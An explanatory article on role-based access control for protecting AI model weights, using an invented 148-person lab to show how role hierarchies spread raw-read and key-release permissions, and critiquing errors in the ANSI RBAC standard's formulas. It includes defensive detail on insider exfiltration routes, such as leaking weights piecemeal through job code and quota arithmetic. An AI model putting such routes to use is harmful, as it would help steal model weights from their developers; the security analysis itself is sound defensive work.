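# Role hierarchies and senior staff's inherited access to AI model weights

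## Roles, permissions and access to model weights

Role-based access control is a way of deciding who may do what on a computer system. An administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as payroll clerk or database operator, and assigns people to the roles that match their work. Many products let the administrator arrange roles in a hierarchy, in which a higher role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. Companies that develop large AI models use these tools to protect their trained models, which are their most valuable files. A hierarchy can give a research director or an executive at such a company access to files they never use in their own work.

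### Weights and checkpoints

A language model consists of a fixed design, called its architecture, and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. California's 2025 law on frontier AI (roughly, the most capable models of the day) similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs (text reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Weights are stored as ordinary but large files. RAND (2024), a US policy research institute, put the leading models of that time in the terabytes.

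A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Engineers save checkpoints at intervals during training, so that a crashed run can resume, and again at the end. A developer may therefore hold many checkpoints of one model, and a late one can be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished version.

Anyone who obtains a model's weights gets the result of its training without paying for it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Rebuilding such a model would take computing power, data and know-how, but someone who has the weights needs only the hardware to run them and the architecture, which RAND thinks a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. Many safeguards are also built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary could remove them and redistribute an unconstrained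 model at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the danger to that of open-weight models, which anyone can download, but potentially without any of the mitigations. A developer cannot recall a leaked copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Regulators have addressed threats to model weights from insiders as well as outside hackers. The California law requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code for companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union. Its signatories commit to protecting a model until they publish its weights or securely delete them, unless the model is weaker than one that is already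 free to download. According to the security association ASIS International, the code also requires an internal registry of every device and location that holds the weights.

### Users, roles and permissions

The usual vocabulary comes from ANSI's *Information Technology* (2004), a standard better known as INCITS 359, which ANSI approved in February 2004. The current edition is a 2012 revision, INCITS's *Information technology* (2012), reaffirmed in 2022. A product must implement the standard's core to conform, but role hierarchies are optional.

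The core has few parts. A user is a person, although the drafters note that the idea could stretch to machines and autonomous agents. A role is a job function within the organisation. A permission is approval to perform an operation, such as read or write, on a protected object, such as a file. Two relations tie these together:

- User assignment, UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES, is the set of pairs that put a person in a role.
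- Permission assignment, PA ⊆ PERMISSIONS × ROLES, is the set of pairs that attach a permission to a role.

A person can have several roles, and a role can have many members. Likewise, a role can have several permissions, and a permission can belong to several roles. Permissions are not assigned directly to people, so to find out whether someone may read a file, an administrator looks up the person's roles and then the permissions of those roles.

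People exercise their permissions in sessions. At the start of a session a user switches on some or all of the roles they belong to, and the session then carries the union of the permissions of the active roles:

permissions(s) = ⋃ { assigned_permissions(r) : r is active in session s }

Take a small case. Ana directs a department that tests models, and Ben is an engineer who reports to her. The company has two roles. Evaluator carries permission to send prompts to a model through an interface. Checkpoint Engineer carries permission to read and write checkpoint files. Ana belongs to Evaluator and Ben belongs to both, so

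UA = {(Ana, Evaluator), (Ben, Evaluator), (Ben, Checkpoint Engineer)}.

Ana manages Ben, but she cannot read a checkpoint because none of her roles includes that permission. Ben can read one only in a session where his Checkpoint Engineer role is active. If he tests prompts with only his Evaluator role active, a malicious script running in that session cannot open the checkpoint files. When he moves to another team, the administrator deletes the pair (Ben, Checkpoint Engineer) and leaves the role intact for his successor.

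*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) explains the practical purpose of assigning permissions through roles by comparing roles with user groups in the Unix operating system. An administrator can easily list the members of a Unix group, but generally has to search the entire file system to learn what the group is allowed to do, because the permissions are attached to individual files and folders. With a proper role, the members and the permissions should be about equally easy to list. Without this, a company with many checkpoints on many machines would have to guess who can read them.

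Roles also help an organisation apply the principle of least privilege, under which each person holds only the permissions their tasks require. But Sandhu and colleagues point out that a security officer can configure roles that violate the principle. Coarse roles tend to do so. At the lowest of RAND's five security levels for weights, SL1, least privilege takes a modest form, based on a few predefined roles such as engineering, human resources and IT. If the engineering role includes permission to read checkpoints, every engineer has it, including those who build the billing page. By SL2, RAND expects the security team to track which people, devices and services can reach which resources, and to frequently remove access that is no longer needed. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes AccessManager, an internal OpenAI system that gives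 researchers least-privilege access for a limited time.

### What "access to the weights" covers

Least privilege is hard to apply to a permission as vague as "access to the weights", because the phrase covers several powers with very different consequences. Model weights need a finer division of powers than the one Sandhu and colleagues describe on older mainframes, where an operator could use every resource but not change permissions, a security officer could change permissions but not use the resources, and an auditor could read the audit trail.

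| Permission | What the holder can do | Could the holder take a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw read | Open the weight files themselves | Yes, directly |
| Write | Save, replace or alter checkpoints | Not by writing alone, but the holder could sabotage the model |
| Storage administration | Manage the disks, backups and settings where the files sit | Yes if the files are unencrypted; otherwise only a scrambled copy |
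| Key release | Release the keys that decrypt the files | Not alone; yes in combination with the encrypted files |
| Running a job | Start a program that loads the weights | Yes, unless something restricts the program or its output |
| Mediated access | Send inputs to the model and receive outputs | No, though outputs can help to train an imitation |
| Log reading | See who used the weights and when | No |
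| Granting access | Put people in roles, or attach permissions to roles | Yes, after granting themselves raw read |

RAND objects to raw read access to model weights because it "enables trivial copying". At SL3, the level meant to withstand insiders and criminal groups, even authorised users do not have this access and instead work through software that makes copying hard.

Encryption splits the ability to copy usable weights between two permissions. At SL2 the weights are encrypted in storage and the keys are kept in a separate management system, so a storage administrator without the keys can copy only unreadable data. A role that combines storage administration with key release is equivalent to raw read access, whatever its title. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, includes a two-person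 rule under which a second person should approve operations, particularly those on the most sensitive models or on the keys that protect them.

Permission to run a job is the hardest to judge from its name. Training, fine-tuning and research into a model's inner workings all involve programs that load the weights, and these programs can often leak them. RAND gives the example of seemingly harmless code that returns a single weight by its position in the file. Anyone who runs it enough times can get the whole model. RAND adds that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, provide full access to the weights. For a researcher who uses such tools, permission to run a job is in practice permission to read the raw weights.

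Developers can separate them by restricting either outputs or inputs. To restrict outputs, RAND suggests letting approved researchers run any code they like in a secure environment, with a quota of perhaps 1 gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to extract a 1-terabyte model. However, RAND advises treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than their stored size, since a compressed or partial copy may still work well, which reduces the time to about eight years. RAND also suggests a cap of, for example, 50 accounts, and an attacker who controlled all 50 could finish in two months. That is an extreme case, but it shows that the quota is far looser than the overall limit RAND gives as an example in the same passage, which is under 1 percent of the weights a year.

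Thiergart and colleagues allow only tested, cryptographically signed code to run next to the weights, and they ban interactive coding there. Permission to run a job then means permission to run an approved program, so the sensitive permission becomes the one to change or approve those programs. At SL2, RAND similarly counts both editing code that can reach the weights and directly accessing the weight files as sensitive interactions.

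Ordinary customers have mediated access to a model, and most employees can work with it in the same way. This access does not expose the weight files, but it does allow distillation, which means training another model on the first model's outputs. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Distillation imitates a model's abilities without copying its weights, and it requires enough queries that monitoring has a chance of detecting it.

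Reading logs and granting access belong on the list even though neither permission gives direct access to a weight file. Auditors need the logs to see whether anyone misused the other permissions, and RAND wants those records kept in a system that accepts new entries but no edits. The power to grant access is easy to overlook because its holder may never have touched a checkpoint. Sandhu and colleagues class it as an administrative permission, separate from permissions on data. Someone who can edit the user and permission assignments (UA and PA) can make themselves a Checkpoint Engineer in one step, unless a second person has to approve the change.

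### Senior roles and senior people

In a role hierarchy, one role is senior to another if it inherits the other's permissions. For example, a Storage Administrator role that inherits from a Storage Operator role is the senior of the two, even if a recent graduate holds it. A chief executive enrolled only in a role for reading financial dashboards may hold no senior role. ANSI defines the hierarchy as a partial order, so some pairs of roles, such as Evaluator and Checkpoint Engineer, have no ranking between them.

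The literature makes the two senses easy to confuse. ANSI calls hierarchies a natural way to structure roles so that they reflect "lines of authority and responsibility", in wording that closely follows Sandhu and colleagues. Their 1996 paper defined a role as a job function or job title, and the 2004 standard kept only the job function. An administrator who takes the advice literally will copy the organisation chart, which the standard does not require. Sandhu and colleagues themselves separate authority from competency, giving the example of a woman who could competently head several departments but has been assigned to head one. A manager can also have authority over the people who handle checkpoints without needing to open the files.

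Ana is senior to Ben in the company, but so far her seniority has given her no extra permissions. It would if an administrator created a Director role, placed it above Checkpoint Engineer in the role hierarchy, and assigned her to it. She could then read every checkpoint that Ben can read, even though nobody had decided that a director of testing needs that access.

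## General and limited role hierarchies

Ana's Director role gave her access to checkpoints through a single link down to the Checkpoint Engineer role. A large company may have hundreds of roles and too many links to remember, so administrators need exact rules for what each link adds. The 2004 ANSI standard has rules for two kinds of hierarchy: a general role hierarchy, in which a role may inherit directly from any number of other roles, and a limited role hierarchy, in which a role may inherit directly from only one. The ideas are sound, but the printed formulas contain mistakes, including one that, read literally, gives a company's most junior roles the permissions of its most senior.

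### The partial order

ANSI defines a role hierarchy as a partial order on the set of roles, written ⪰. r1 ⪰ r2 means that r1 is senior to r2 or is the same role. It holds only if r1 has every permission of r2 and every user of r1 is also a user of r2. Ana, a Director, therefore also counts as a user of Checkpoint Engineer.

A partial order has three properties:

- Reflexivity: r ⪰ r. Every role inherits from itself. This looks like an empty statement, but it lets one formula cover direct and inherited permissions together.
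- Antisymmetry: if r1 ⪰ r2 and r2 ⪰ r1, then r1 = r2. Two different roles cannot inherit from each other, so the hierarchy has no loops.
- Transitivity: if r1 ⪰ r2 and r2 ⪰ r3, then r1 ⪰ r3. A role inherits from the roles directly below it, from the roles below those, and so on to the bottom.

Access to weights spreads because role inheritance is transitive. If Director inherits from Checkpoint Engineer, an administrator who places a new Vice President role above Director also lets the vice president read checkpoints. The administrator does not have to mention Checkpoint Engineer, and may not know that Director inherits from it.

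The ban on loops matters less than it might seem, because the roles in a loop would just have identical permissions, as Liu and Stoller point out in *Role-Based Access Control*, a simplified rewriting of the standard. They offer a version that allows loops, partly because an administrator could later remove one link and keep the rest. Loops would be unhelpful for roles near the weights, since a permission attached to any role in the loop would reach all of them.

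Roles can also have identical permissions without any inheritance between them. ANSI's introductory wording blurs this, because under it r1 inherits r2 "if all privileges of r2 are also privileges of r1". Li, Byun and Bertino object in *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control* that two roles with the same permissions would then inherit from each other, which antisymmetry forbids. The hierarchy would also change whenever somebody edited a role's permissions. Inherited permissions have to follow from the links an administrator creates between roles, not the other way around.

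### An invented laboratory

This example uses an invented AI laboratory with 148 employees, each of whom belongs directly to one role. Nobody belongs directly to Staff, a base role for things like email and the staff calendar.

| Role | People | Roles directly below | Direct permission on weights or keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Technology Officer (CTO) | 1 | Research Lead, Infrastructure Manager, Security Manager | None |
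| Research Lead | 8 | Training Engineer, Evaluator | None |
| Training Engineer | 12 | Researcher | Raw read |
| Evaluator | 15 | Researcher | None |
| Researcher | 60 | Staff | None |
| Infrastructure Manager | 3 | Storage Operator | None |
| Storage Operator | 4 | Infrastructure Engineer | Raw read |
| Infrastructure Engineer | 30 | Staff | None |
| Security Manager | 2 | Key Custodian | None |
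| Key Custodian | 3 | Security Analyst | Key release |
| Security Analyst | 10 | Staff | None |

Training Engineers need raw read access to load and save checkpoints during training runs, and Storage Operators have it because they maintain the file system. The lab encrypts its stored checkpoints, and Key Custodians can release the keys.

This is a general hierarchy, because Research Lead has two roles directly below it and the CTO role has three. Li and colleagues describe two uses for such links. Several roles can share the permissions of one role, as when Cardiologist and Dermatologist both inherit from Doctor, or one role can aggregate the permissions of several, as when Project Manager inherits from Programmer and Quality Assurer. In the lab, Training Engineer and Evaluator share Researcher's permissions, while Research Lead and the CTO role aggregate the permissions of the roles below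 them.

Sharing is easier to justify than aggregation. Many people need the same general permissions, and ANSI justifies hierarchies on the grounds that attaching these to every role separately would be inefficient. If the lab adds a new calendar system, the administrator attaches one permission to Staff and all 148 people can use it. Aggregation also saves work, but it combines permissions that the lab may have meant to keep separate.

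### Authorized users and authorized permissions

The assigned users of a role are the people who belong to it directly. Its authorized users also include everyone who belongs to a role senior to it:

authorized_users(r) = { u : (u, r′) ∈ UA for some r′ ⪰ r }

The formula gives everyone in r or in any role senior to it. People in r are included because the seniority relation is reflexive.

For Training Engineer, this gives 21 people: the 12 engineers, the 8 Research Leads and the CTO. For Storage Operator, it gives 8: the 4 operators, the 3 Infrastructure Managers and the CTO. Because the CTO is in both groups, 28 different people have raw read. Only 16 of them belong to a role that carries the permission directly, and the other 12 inherit it through the role hierarchy.

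The formula for permissions goes in the opposite direction. It starts at r and collects the permissions of every role junior to it:

authorized_permissions(r) = { p : (p, r′) ∈ PA for some r′ with r ⪰ r′ }

Every other role in the lab is below the CTO role, so the CTO has every permission that the administrator has attached to any role. The CTO gets raw read through both Research Lead and Infrastructure Manager, so removing only one of those links would not take it away.

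The CTO also inherits key release through the Security Manager role. Six people have that permission: three Key Custodians, two Security Managers and the CTO. Of the 148 people, only the CTO has both raw read and key release, and so could take an encrypted checkpoint from storage and unlock it alone. Anyone who took over the CTO's account could try the same. No single assignment in the table shows this, because the CTO role has no direct permission on weights or keys.

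These counts cover what people may obtain through the hierarchy. How a product handles sessions determines whether an inherited permission is available at login.

### The reversed permissions formula

The 2004 standard prints the permissions formula with its order reversed:

authorized_permissions(r) = { p : r′ ⪰ r, (p, r′) ∈ PA }

This formula collects permissions from the roles above r instead of the roles below it. Li and colleagues correct the condition r′ ⪰ r to r ⪰ r′. The same error appears in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001), the proposal from which the standard developed. The error probably came from copying the formula for authorized users, where r′ ⪰ r is correct.

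Read literally, the formula would give junior roles the permissions of senior ones. Staff would acquire raw read from Training Engineer and Storage Operator, and key release from Key Custodian, because all three roles are senior to it. Everyone in the lab is an authorized user of Staff, so all 148 people could copy and unlock a checkpoint. Research Lead, however, would not inherit raw read from Training Engineer.

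An attentive reader would notice the error, because the formula contradicts the definition of the hierarchy just before it, which requires the junior role's permissions to be a subset of the senior role's. The formula also contradicts UserPermissions, a function later in the standard that lists everything a person can do. That function correctly starts from the person's roles, goes down to the junior roles and collects their permissions.

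Two neighbouring functions have a different fault. RolePermissions should list every permission that a role has directly or by inheritance, and RoleOperationsOnObject should do the same for a single object such as a file. Both formulas go through the junior roles but look up the original role's permissions each time. Applied literally to Research Lead, either formula would leave out raw read, because that permission belongs to Training Engineer. A reviewer relying on the result would conclude that the eight leads cannot open the weights. Liu and Stoller's version looks up the junior roles' permissions, so it returns the right list.

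None of this shows that any commercial product inherits permissions in the wrong direction, but an administrator can check by creating two test roles, placing one above the other and attaching a harmless permission to the junior role. The senior role should gain that permission, while a different permission attached to the senior role should not pass to the junior role.

### Adding and removing links

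An administrator builds a hierarchy one link at a time. ANSI's command for this, AddInheritance, makes one existing role directly senior to another, unless the link already exists or would create a loop. Because seniority is transitive, the senior role and every role above it become senior to the junior role and every role below it.

Suppose the lab suspects someone of copying files from storage. To let the Security Analysts investigate, the administrator temporarily places their role above Storage Operator. The ten analysts gain raw read. The three Key Custodians and two Security Managers also gain it because their roles are above Security Analyst, though the administrator probably thought only about the analysts. The number of people with raw read rises from 28 to 43, and the number who have both raw read and key release rises from one to six.

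Removing the link afterwards may not restore the earlier state. The ANSI standard defines the hierarchy as the complete partial order and doesn't record which relationships an administrator created and which were implied by transitivity. An annex to the standard allows a product to handle the removal in either of two ways, and both give the wrong result here.

If the product preserves implied relationships, the analysts lose raw read but the Key Custodians and Security Managers keep it. That leaves 33 people with raw read, six of whom still have key release too. If the product discards implied relationships, the five custodians and managers also lose raw read, but the whole security branch loses its connection to Staff, and fifteen people lose their email. Security Analyst was directly above Staff at the start. The temporary link also put it above Staff through Storage Operator and Infrastructure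 Engineer, so the partial order no longer counted the original link as direct. When the administrator cuts the temporary link, no connection to Staff remains.

Li and colleagues identified this problem using a similar example, in which engineers temporarily help with quality assurance. They propose storing only the links that administrators have created and working out the partial order from them whenever a system needs it. Liu and Stoller do the same in their rewriting, so adding a link and then removing it leaves the hierarchy unchanged. In the lab, the count would return to 28 and everyone would keep their email.

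Three of the standard's original proposers, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu (2007), replied to the critique in *RBAC Standard Rationale* and defended the partial order as a deliberate choice. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's earlier model had arranged roles in a tree, and later work moved to partial orders because they are more flexible. The three proposers suggested delegation for temporary arrangements and noted that vendors can add their own commands for deleting links. They also described the standard as retaining implied links after a deletion, although the formal command in the 2004 text discards them and the annex permits both.

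Delegation would have worked for the suspected theft if somebody had thought of it in time. But people often grant temporary access in a hurry, and a lab should be able to revoke it without guessing what else will change. A list of the links that administrators created also lets a reviewer ask who put Security Analyst above Storage Operator and why, which the reviewer can't tell from the partial order alone. Li and colleagues have the better case on this point, at least for systems that protect something as hard to recover as model weights.

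### Limited hierarchies

In a limited hierarchy, a role may have any number of roles directly above it but only one directly below. ANSI included this version because some products support only restricted hierarchies, which still offer much more than roles with no hierarchy.

Most of the laboratory already complies. Only Research Lead, with two roles directly below it, and the CTO role, with three, break the limit. To move to a product that supports only limited hierarchies, the administrator must choose one role to keep below each of them. That makes six possible arrangements:

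| Kept below Research Lead | Kept below CTO | People with raw read | People with key release | People with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Engineer | Research Lead | 28 | 5 | 0 |
| Training Engineer | Infrastructure Manager | 28 | 5 | 0 |
| Training Engineer | Security Manager | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| Evaluator | Infrastructure Manager | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Evaluator | Research Lead | 19 | 5 | 0 |
| Evaluator | Security Manager | 19 | 6 | 0 |

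If Research Lead still inherits from Training Engineer and the CTO role still inherits from Research Lead, 28 people still have raw read access. The CTO no longer inherits that access through Infrastructure Manager but still inherits it through Research Lead. However, the CTO loses key release, so nobody can both read the files and unlock them.

If Research Lead keeps only Evaluator and the CTO role keeps only Security Manager, the eight leads and the CTO lose raw read, which leaves 19 people with it. The CTO still has key release. Both arrangements satisfy the limit, so the difference between 28 and 19 people comes entirely from the administrator's choices.

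No arrangement in the table gets below 19, because the three Infrastructure Managers inherit raw read from Storage Operator in all of them. The limit does not affect this link, because Infrastructure Manager has only one role directly below it. An administrator who thinks the managers do not need to open weight files has to remove the link separately, or keep the permission in a private role that no other role inherits from.

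The limit guarantees that the roles below any given role form a single path. In the first arrangement, the path from the CTO role runs through Research Lead, Training Engineer and Researcher to Staff. Inheritance can therefore combine two roles' permissions only if one role is above the other. Training Engineer and Key Custodian are on separate branches, so no role can inherit from both. Li and colleagues say more generally that this kind of hierarchy supports sharing but cannot aggregate the permissions of more than one role. A reviewer can also find everything a role inherits by following one path downwards.

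A limited hierarchy can still concentrate access more than a general one if the administrator puts the wrong roles on the same path, because permissions accumulate along it. In the first arrangement, for example, the lab might make the analysts' access to storage permanent by putting Storage Operator, instead of Staff, directly below Security Analyst. Every role would still have at most one role directly below it, and the analysts would still inherit from Staff further down the path. But Security Analyst, Key Custodian and Security Manager would now all inherit raw read, so 43 people would have it. Five of them, the Key Custodians and Security Managers, could also release keys, whereas only one person had both permissions in the original general hierarchy.

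A person can also get around the limit by belonging to several roles, because the limit restricts links between roles, while the standard's core allows a user to have any number of roles. If the CTO complains about losing access, the administrator can restore all of it by adding the CTO directly to Research Lead, Infrastructure Manager and Security Manager. Ferraiolo and colleagues touch on this when they draw users as points in the hierarchy. In their accounting example, John fits into a limited hierarchy because he belongs directly to one role, Cashier Supervisor, while Frank's role assignments do not fit. Direct assignments are at least recorded under the CTO's name, which makes the combination easier to find than one produced by inheritance.

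Liu and Stoller see little motivation for limited hierarchies. Some programming languages let a class inherit from only one other class, which avoids conflicts between two inherited definitions of the same operation. Roles don't have this problem, because their permissions add up. Liu and Stoller accept that a role with several others below it may become too powerful, but they reply that this can happen in other ways too, and that separation of duty is the proper control. The laboratory's case mostly supports their view. The limit kept raw read and key release apart only while the two permissions were on different branches and nobody belonged to roles on both. A lab that wants to keep them apart should have a rule that names both permissions.

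The limit may still be useful because it makes the administrator decide whether a Research Lead should inherit from Training Engineer or Evaluator. The general hierarchy let the lab choose both without thinking about it. If the leads keep only Evaluator but need to see training results, the administrator can assign the permission to view those results directly to Research Lead and leave raw read where it is.

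### The faulty definition of the limit

ANSI's description of limited hierarchies in words is clear, but the printed formula does not match it. For all roles r, r1 and r2, it requires:

(r ⪰ r1 and r ⪰ r2) ⇒ r1 = r2

The formula was intended to require that two roles directly below r be the same role, but ⪰ covers all the roles below r, at any depth. Research Lead is above Training Engineer, which is above Researcher, so Research Lead is above both. The formula therefore requires Training Engineer and Researcher to be the same role. Li and colleagues conclude that the formula limits hierarchies to a height of two, so a role could have another below it, but that lower role could have none below it.

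Reflexivity makes the formula even stricter. In a hierarchy of height two with only Training Engineer and Researcher, Training Engineer ⪰ Researcher, and Training Engineer ⪰ Training Engineer because every role inherits from itself. The formula then requires Training Engineer and Researcher to be the same role. The same argument applies to any pair, so no role can inherit from a different one. A hierarchy that satisfies the printed formula therefore has a maximum height of one and is just a list of unconnected roles.

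Li and colleagues correct the limit by replacing ⪰ with ≻≻, ANSI's symbol for the relation between a role and one directly below it. But the definition of that relation is also faulty. It is that r1 ≻≻ r2 if r1 ⪰ r2 and there is no role r3 such that r1 ⪰ r3 ⪰ r2, "where r1≠r2 and r2≠r3". This allows r3 to be r1 itself. Training Engineer therefore counts as lying between itself and Researcher, so Researcher does not count as directly below it. For the same reason, no role counts as directly below any other.

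Li and colleagues notice this and change r1 ≠ r2 to r1 ≠ r3, which restores the connection between Training Engineer and Researcher. But Training Engineer still counts as directly below itself, because no other role lies in between. It therefore has two roles directly below it, itself and Researcher, which the corrected limit forbids.

Liu and Stoller identify this problem with reflexive pairs and trace its effect on the AddInheritance command. In a limited hierarchy, the command works only if the upper role has nothing directly below it. Since every role is directly below itself, the condition is "always false", so an administrator could never add a link.

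A definition that works has to exclude the reflexive case as well:

r1 ≻≻ r2 if r1 ⪰ r2, r1 ≠ r2, and no third role r3 satisfies r1 ⪰ r3 ⪰ r2

(r ≻≻ r1 and r ≻≻ r2) ⇒ r1 = r2

With these two lines, all six arrangements in the table satisfy the limit, and the original laboratory correctly fails it at Research Lead and CTO. Liu and Stoller use a simpler method. They apply the limit to the list of links that administrators have created, in which no role may link to itself, so they do not need to define "directly below".

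It is uncertain whether the 2012 revision of INCITS 359 corrected the reversed permissions formula or the faulty limit. In 2007, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu thanked the critics for pointing out technical errors and said that an amendment to fix such errors typically takes a few months, but they did not discuss the two formulas individually. The revision was an obvious opportunity to correct both. However, Huynh, Frappier and colleagues (2016), in *A formal validation of the RBAC ANSI 2012 standard using B*, checked it with a formal specification method and reported logical errors, inconsistencies, missing preconditions and typing errors. That description could cover the faults in these two formulas, but also many others. ANSI's catalogue entry for the 2017 reaffirmation of the revised standard lists no amendments or corrections.

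Huynh and colleagues conclude that human review is not enough to produce an error-free standard, and they offer a corrected version in the formal notation. The history of these formulas supports their conclusion, since both mistakes were in the 2001 proposal and remained in 2004 after several rounds of public review. A developer who builds access controls for weights should work from a corrected version and test the result, whichever edition a vendor cites.

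### Trees and inverted trees

The annexes to the 2004 standard describe a limited hierarchy as a tree or an inverted tree, and in one annex the AddInheritance command limits a role to a single role either directly above or directly below it. The main text permits only the limit on roles directly below. Ferraiolo and colleagues also note that one could define a similar limit for inverted trees.

The terms "tree" and "inverted tree" are not much help, because writers use them in opposite ways. Ferraiolo and colleagues call a hierarchy with one role directly below each role a tree, while Li and colleagues call it a forest of inverted trees. It is safer to ask whether a product limits the number of roles directly above each role or directly below it.

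In an organisation chart, each employee usually reports to one manager, who may have many reports. The laboratory's hierarchy differs because Staff has three roles directly above it and Researcher has two. To leave each role with at most one directly above it, the administrator can keep Staff below Researcher alone and Researcher below Training Engineer alone. Evaluator, Infrastructure Engineer and Security Analyst then lose some inherited general permissions, so the administrator assigns those permissions to them directly.

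This takes some work and does nothing to protect the weights. The CTO role still has Research Lead, Infrastructure Manager and Security Manager directly below it, because the new limit does not restrict how many roles a senior role can inherit from. Twenty-eight people still have raw read, six still have key release, and the CTO still has both. The limit prevents two separate branches from inheriting the same role's permissions, which is the sharing that made Staff and Researcher convenient.

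A company that copies its reporting lines into its access controls will tend to produce this shape. A limit on the hierarchy keeps storage and key management apart only if it restricts the number of roles directly below each role, and only while the two functions stay on separate paths. An administrator may assume that any product described as supporting "limited hierarchies" provides this separation.

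## Holding a junior role's permissions and activating them

Carla is one of the invented laboratory's eight Research Leads. Her role is above Training Engineer in the hierarchy, and Training Engineer carries raw read. When she logs in to answer her email, she may already be able to copy a checkpoint, or she may have to activate Training Engineer first. Which of these applies depends on the product, because "Research Lead inherits from Training Engineer" can describe either arrangement.

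### Three meanings of "inherits"

Li and colleagues distinguish three meanings, which a product can combine:

- User inheritance: everyone in the senior role also counts as a member of the junior role. Carla may activate Training Engineer although nobody assigned her to it.
- Permission inheritance: the senior role carries the junior role's permissions. Carla has raw read whenever Research Lead is active.
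- Activation inheritance: activating the senior role also activates the junior one. When Carla activates Research Lead, the system switches on Training Engineer too.

| Only kind of inheritance in use | Can Carla activate Training Engineer by itself? | Does she have raw read after selecting only Research Lead? | Does Training Engineer then count as active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | No | No |
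| Permission | No | Yes | No |
| Activation | No | Yes | Yes |

In a system with no sessions and no separation of duty, user and permission inheritance have the same effect, because only a person's total set of permissions matters. They differ when the system has sessions. With user inheritance alone, Carla has to know that raw read belongs to Training Engineer and activate that role when she needs the permission. With permission inheritance she doesn't have to do this, but she has raw read in every session where she works as a Research Lead. Li and colleagues consider permission inheritance more user-friendly but prefer user inheritance for least privilege, because it lets people activate a less powerful role when that is enough.

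Carla would not notice any difference between permission and activation inheritance. The two differ in which roles the system lists as active, and this matters once a rule forbids certain roles from being active together.

### What the standard leaves to implementers

ANSI's 2004 definition of a hierarchy combines user and permission inheritance. An annex lets implementers decide whether activating a role also activates the roles it inherits or whether the user must activate those explicitly. Each session starts with a default set of active roles, which may include some or all of the inherited ones. A vendor could therefore start Carla's sessions with Training Engineer active and still conform to the standard.

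The formula for access checks adds another uncertainty. ANSI's function CheckAccess allows an operation in session s only if an active role carries the permission directly:

(p, r) ∈ PA for some role r active in s

A check that took account of permission inheritance would also look at the roles below:

(p, r′) ∈ PA for some r′ with r ⪰ r′, where r is active in s

ANSI rewrote several functions for use with hierarchies, but not this one. Liu and Stoller follow the formula literally, so in their version Carla cannot open a checkpoint with only Research Lead active. She has to find and activate the role that carries the permission. They suggest adding a query for finding that role, which the standard lacks. Li and colleagues infer from the standard that permission inheritance applies in sessions and activation inheritance does not. In the 1996 model by Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, each session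 also had the permissions of every role below the active ones.

The formula supports Liu and Stoller, while the definition of a hierarchy supports Li and colleagues. Two vendors could therefore both claim to follow the standard even if one gives Carla raw read as soon as she activates Research Lead and the other does not.

Revoking access may not affect sessions that are already open. When an administrator removes someone from a role, ANSI allows the product to end the person's session, switch off the role, or wait for the session to finish normally. The formal command for removing a link between two roles changes only the hierarchy. Suppose Carla has activated Training Engineer and the administrator then removes its link to Research Lead. Read literally, the access check still passes because her active role has raw read, so she keeps her access until the session ends. A lab that revokes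 access to weights should also close the affected sessions.

### The 2007 exchange

Li and colleagues made five suggestions for the standard, and Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu answered them all in *RBAC Standard Rationale*. One concerned the disputed rule for deleting links. Another concerned redundancy, because the standard's commands separately update UA and a list of each role's users, although either can be worked out from the other. *RBAC Standard Rationale* replies that the extra definitions make the model easier to read and that no product has to store them. The other three suggestions affect what Carla can do in a session.

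Li and colleagues wanted sessions to be optional. Central management products such as SAM Jupiter and IBM Tivoli assign people to roles, then create the matching accounts, group memberships and access lists on the machines where people work. These products are among the most important applications of roles, but they do not conform to the standard because they have no sessions of their own. The standard's proposers answered that sessions distinguish roles from traditional groups, and that without sessions all of a person's roles are always active, which can violate least privilege. They argued that a central product meets the requirements when combined with the sessions on the machines it manages, and gave the example of the Role Control Center, developed at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

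That example does not help their case much. When someone logs in to a machine managed by the Role Control Center, the session includes the groups that match the person's roles, and the proposers count those roles as active. By their description, the person cannot choose a smaller set of roles. This choice is valuable, as the proposers say, but the critics are right that some important products do not offer it. A lab buying such a product should ask whether a lead can open a session without Training Engineer, because a product can support sessions without allowing this.

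The critics also wanted the standard to accept products in which a person can activate only one role at a time, such as Security-Enhanced Linux. ANSI's core excludes them because it requires products to let people use the permissions of several roles at once. Li and colleagues argue that single-role sessions make least privilege easier to enforce and review. The laboratory's CTO is authorized for 12 roles, counting Staff, so with single-role sessions a reviewer has 12 sets of permissions to examine. If the CTO can activate any combination of roles, there are 4,095 combinations, though many of them give the same permissions. Single-role sessions also have a safer default, because people can't combine the permissions of two roles unless an administrator creates a role that includes both. If several roles can be active at once, people can combine theirs freely until someone writes a rule against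 it.

The proposers said they had left out single-role systems after considerable debate. They expected that administrators of such systems would create broad roles covering entire jobs, or that people would log off and on many times in a work session. People might also end up with several accounts each, which causes problems for accountability. If people can activate several roles, administrators can define narrow roles for single tasks. Part of this reply doesn't address the criticism, because it concerns systems in which a person can *belong* to only one role, while the critics were discussing systems that limit how many roles a person can *activate*.

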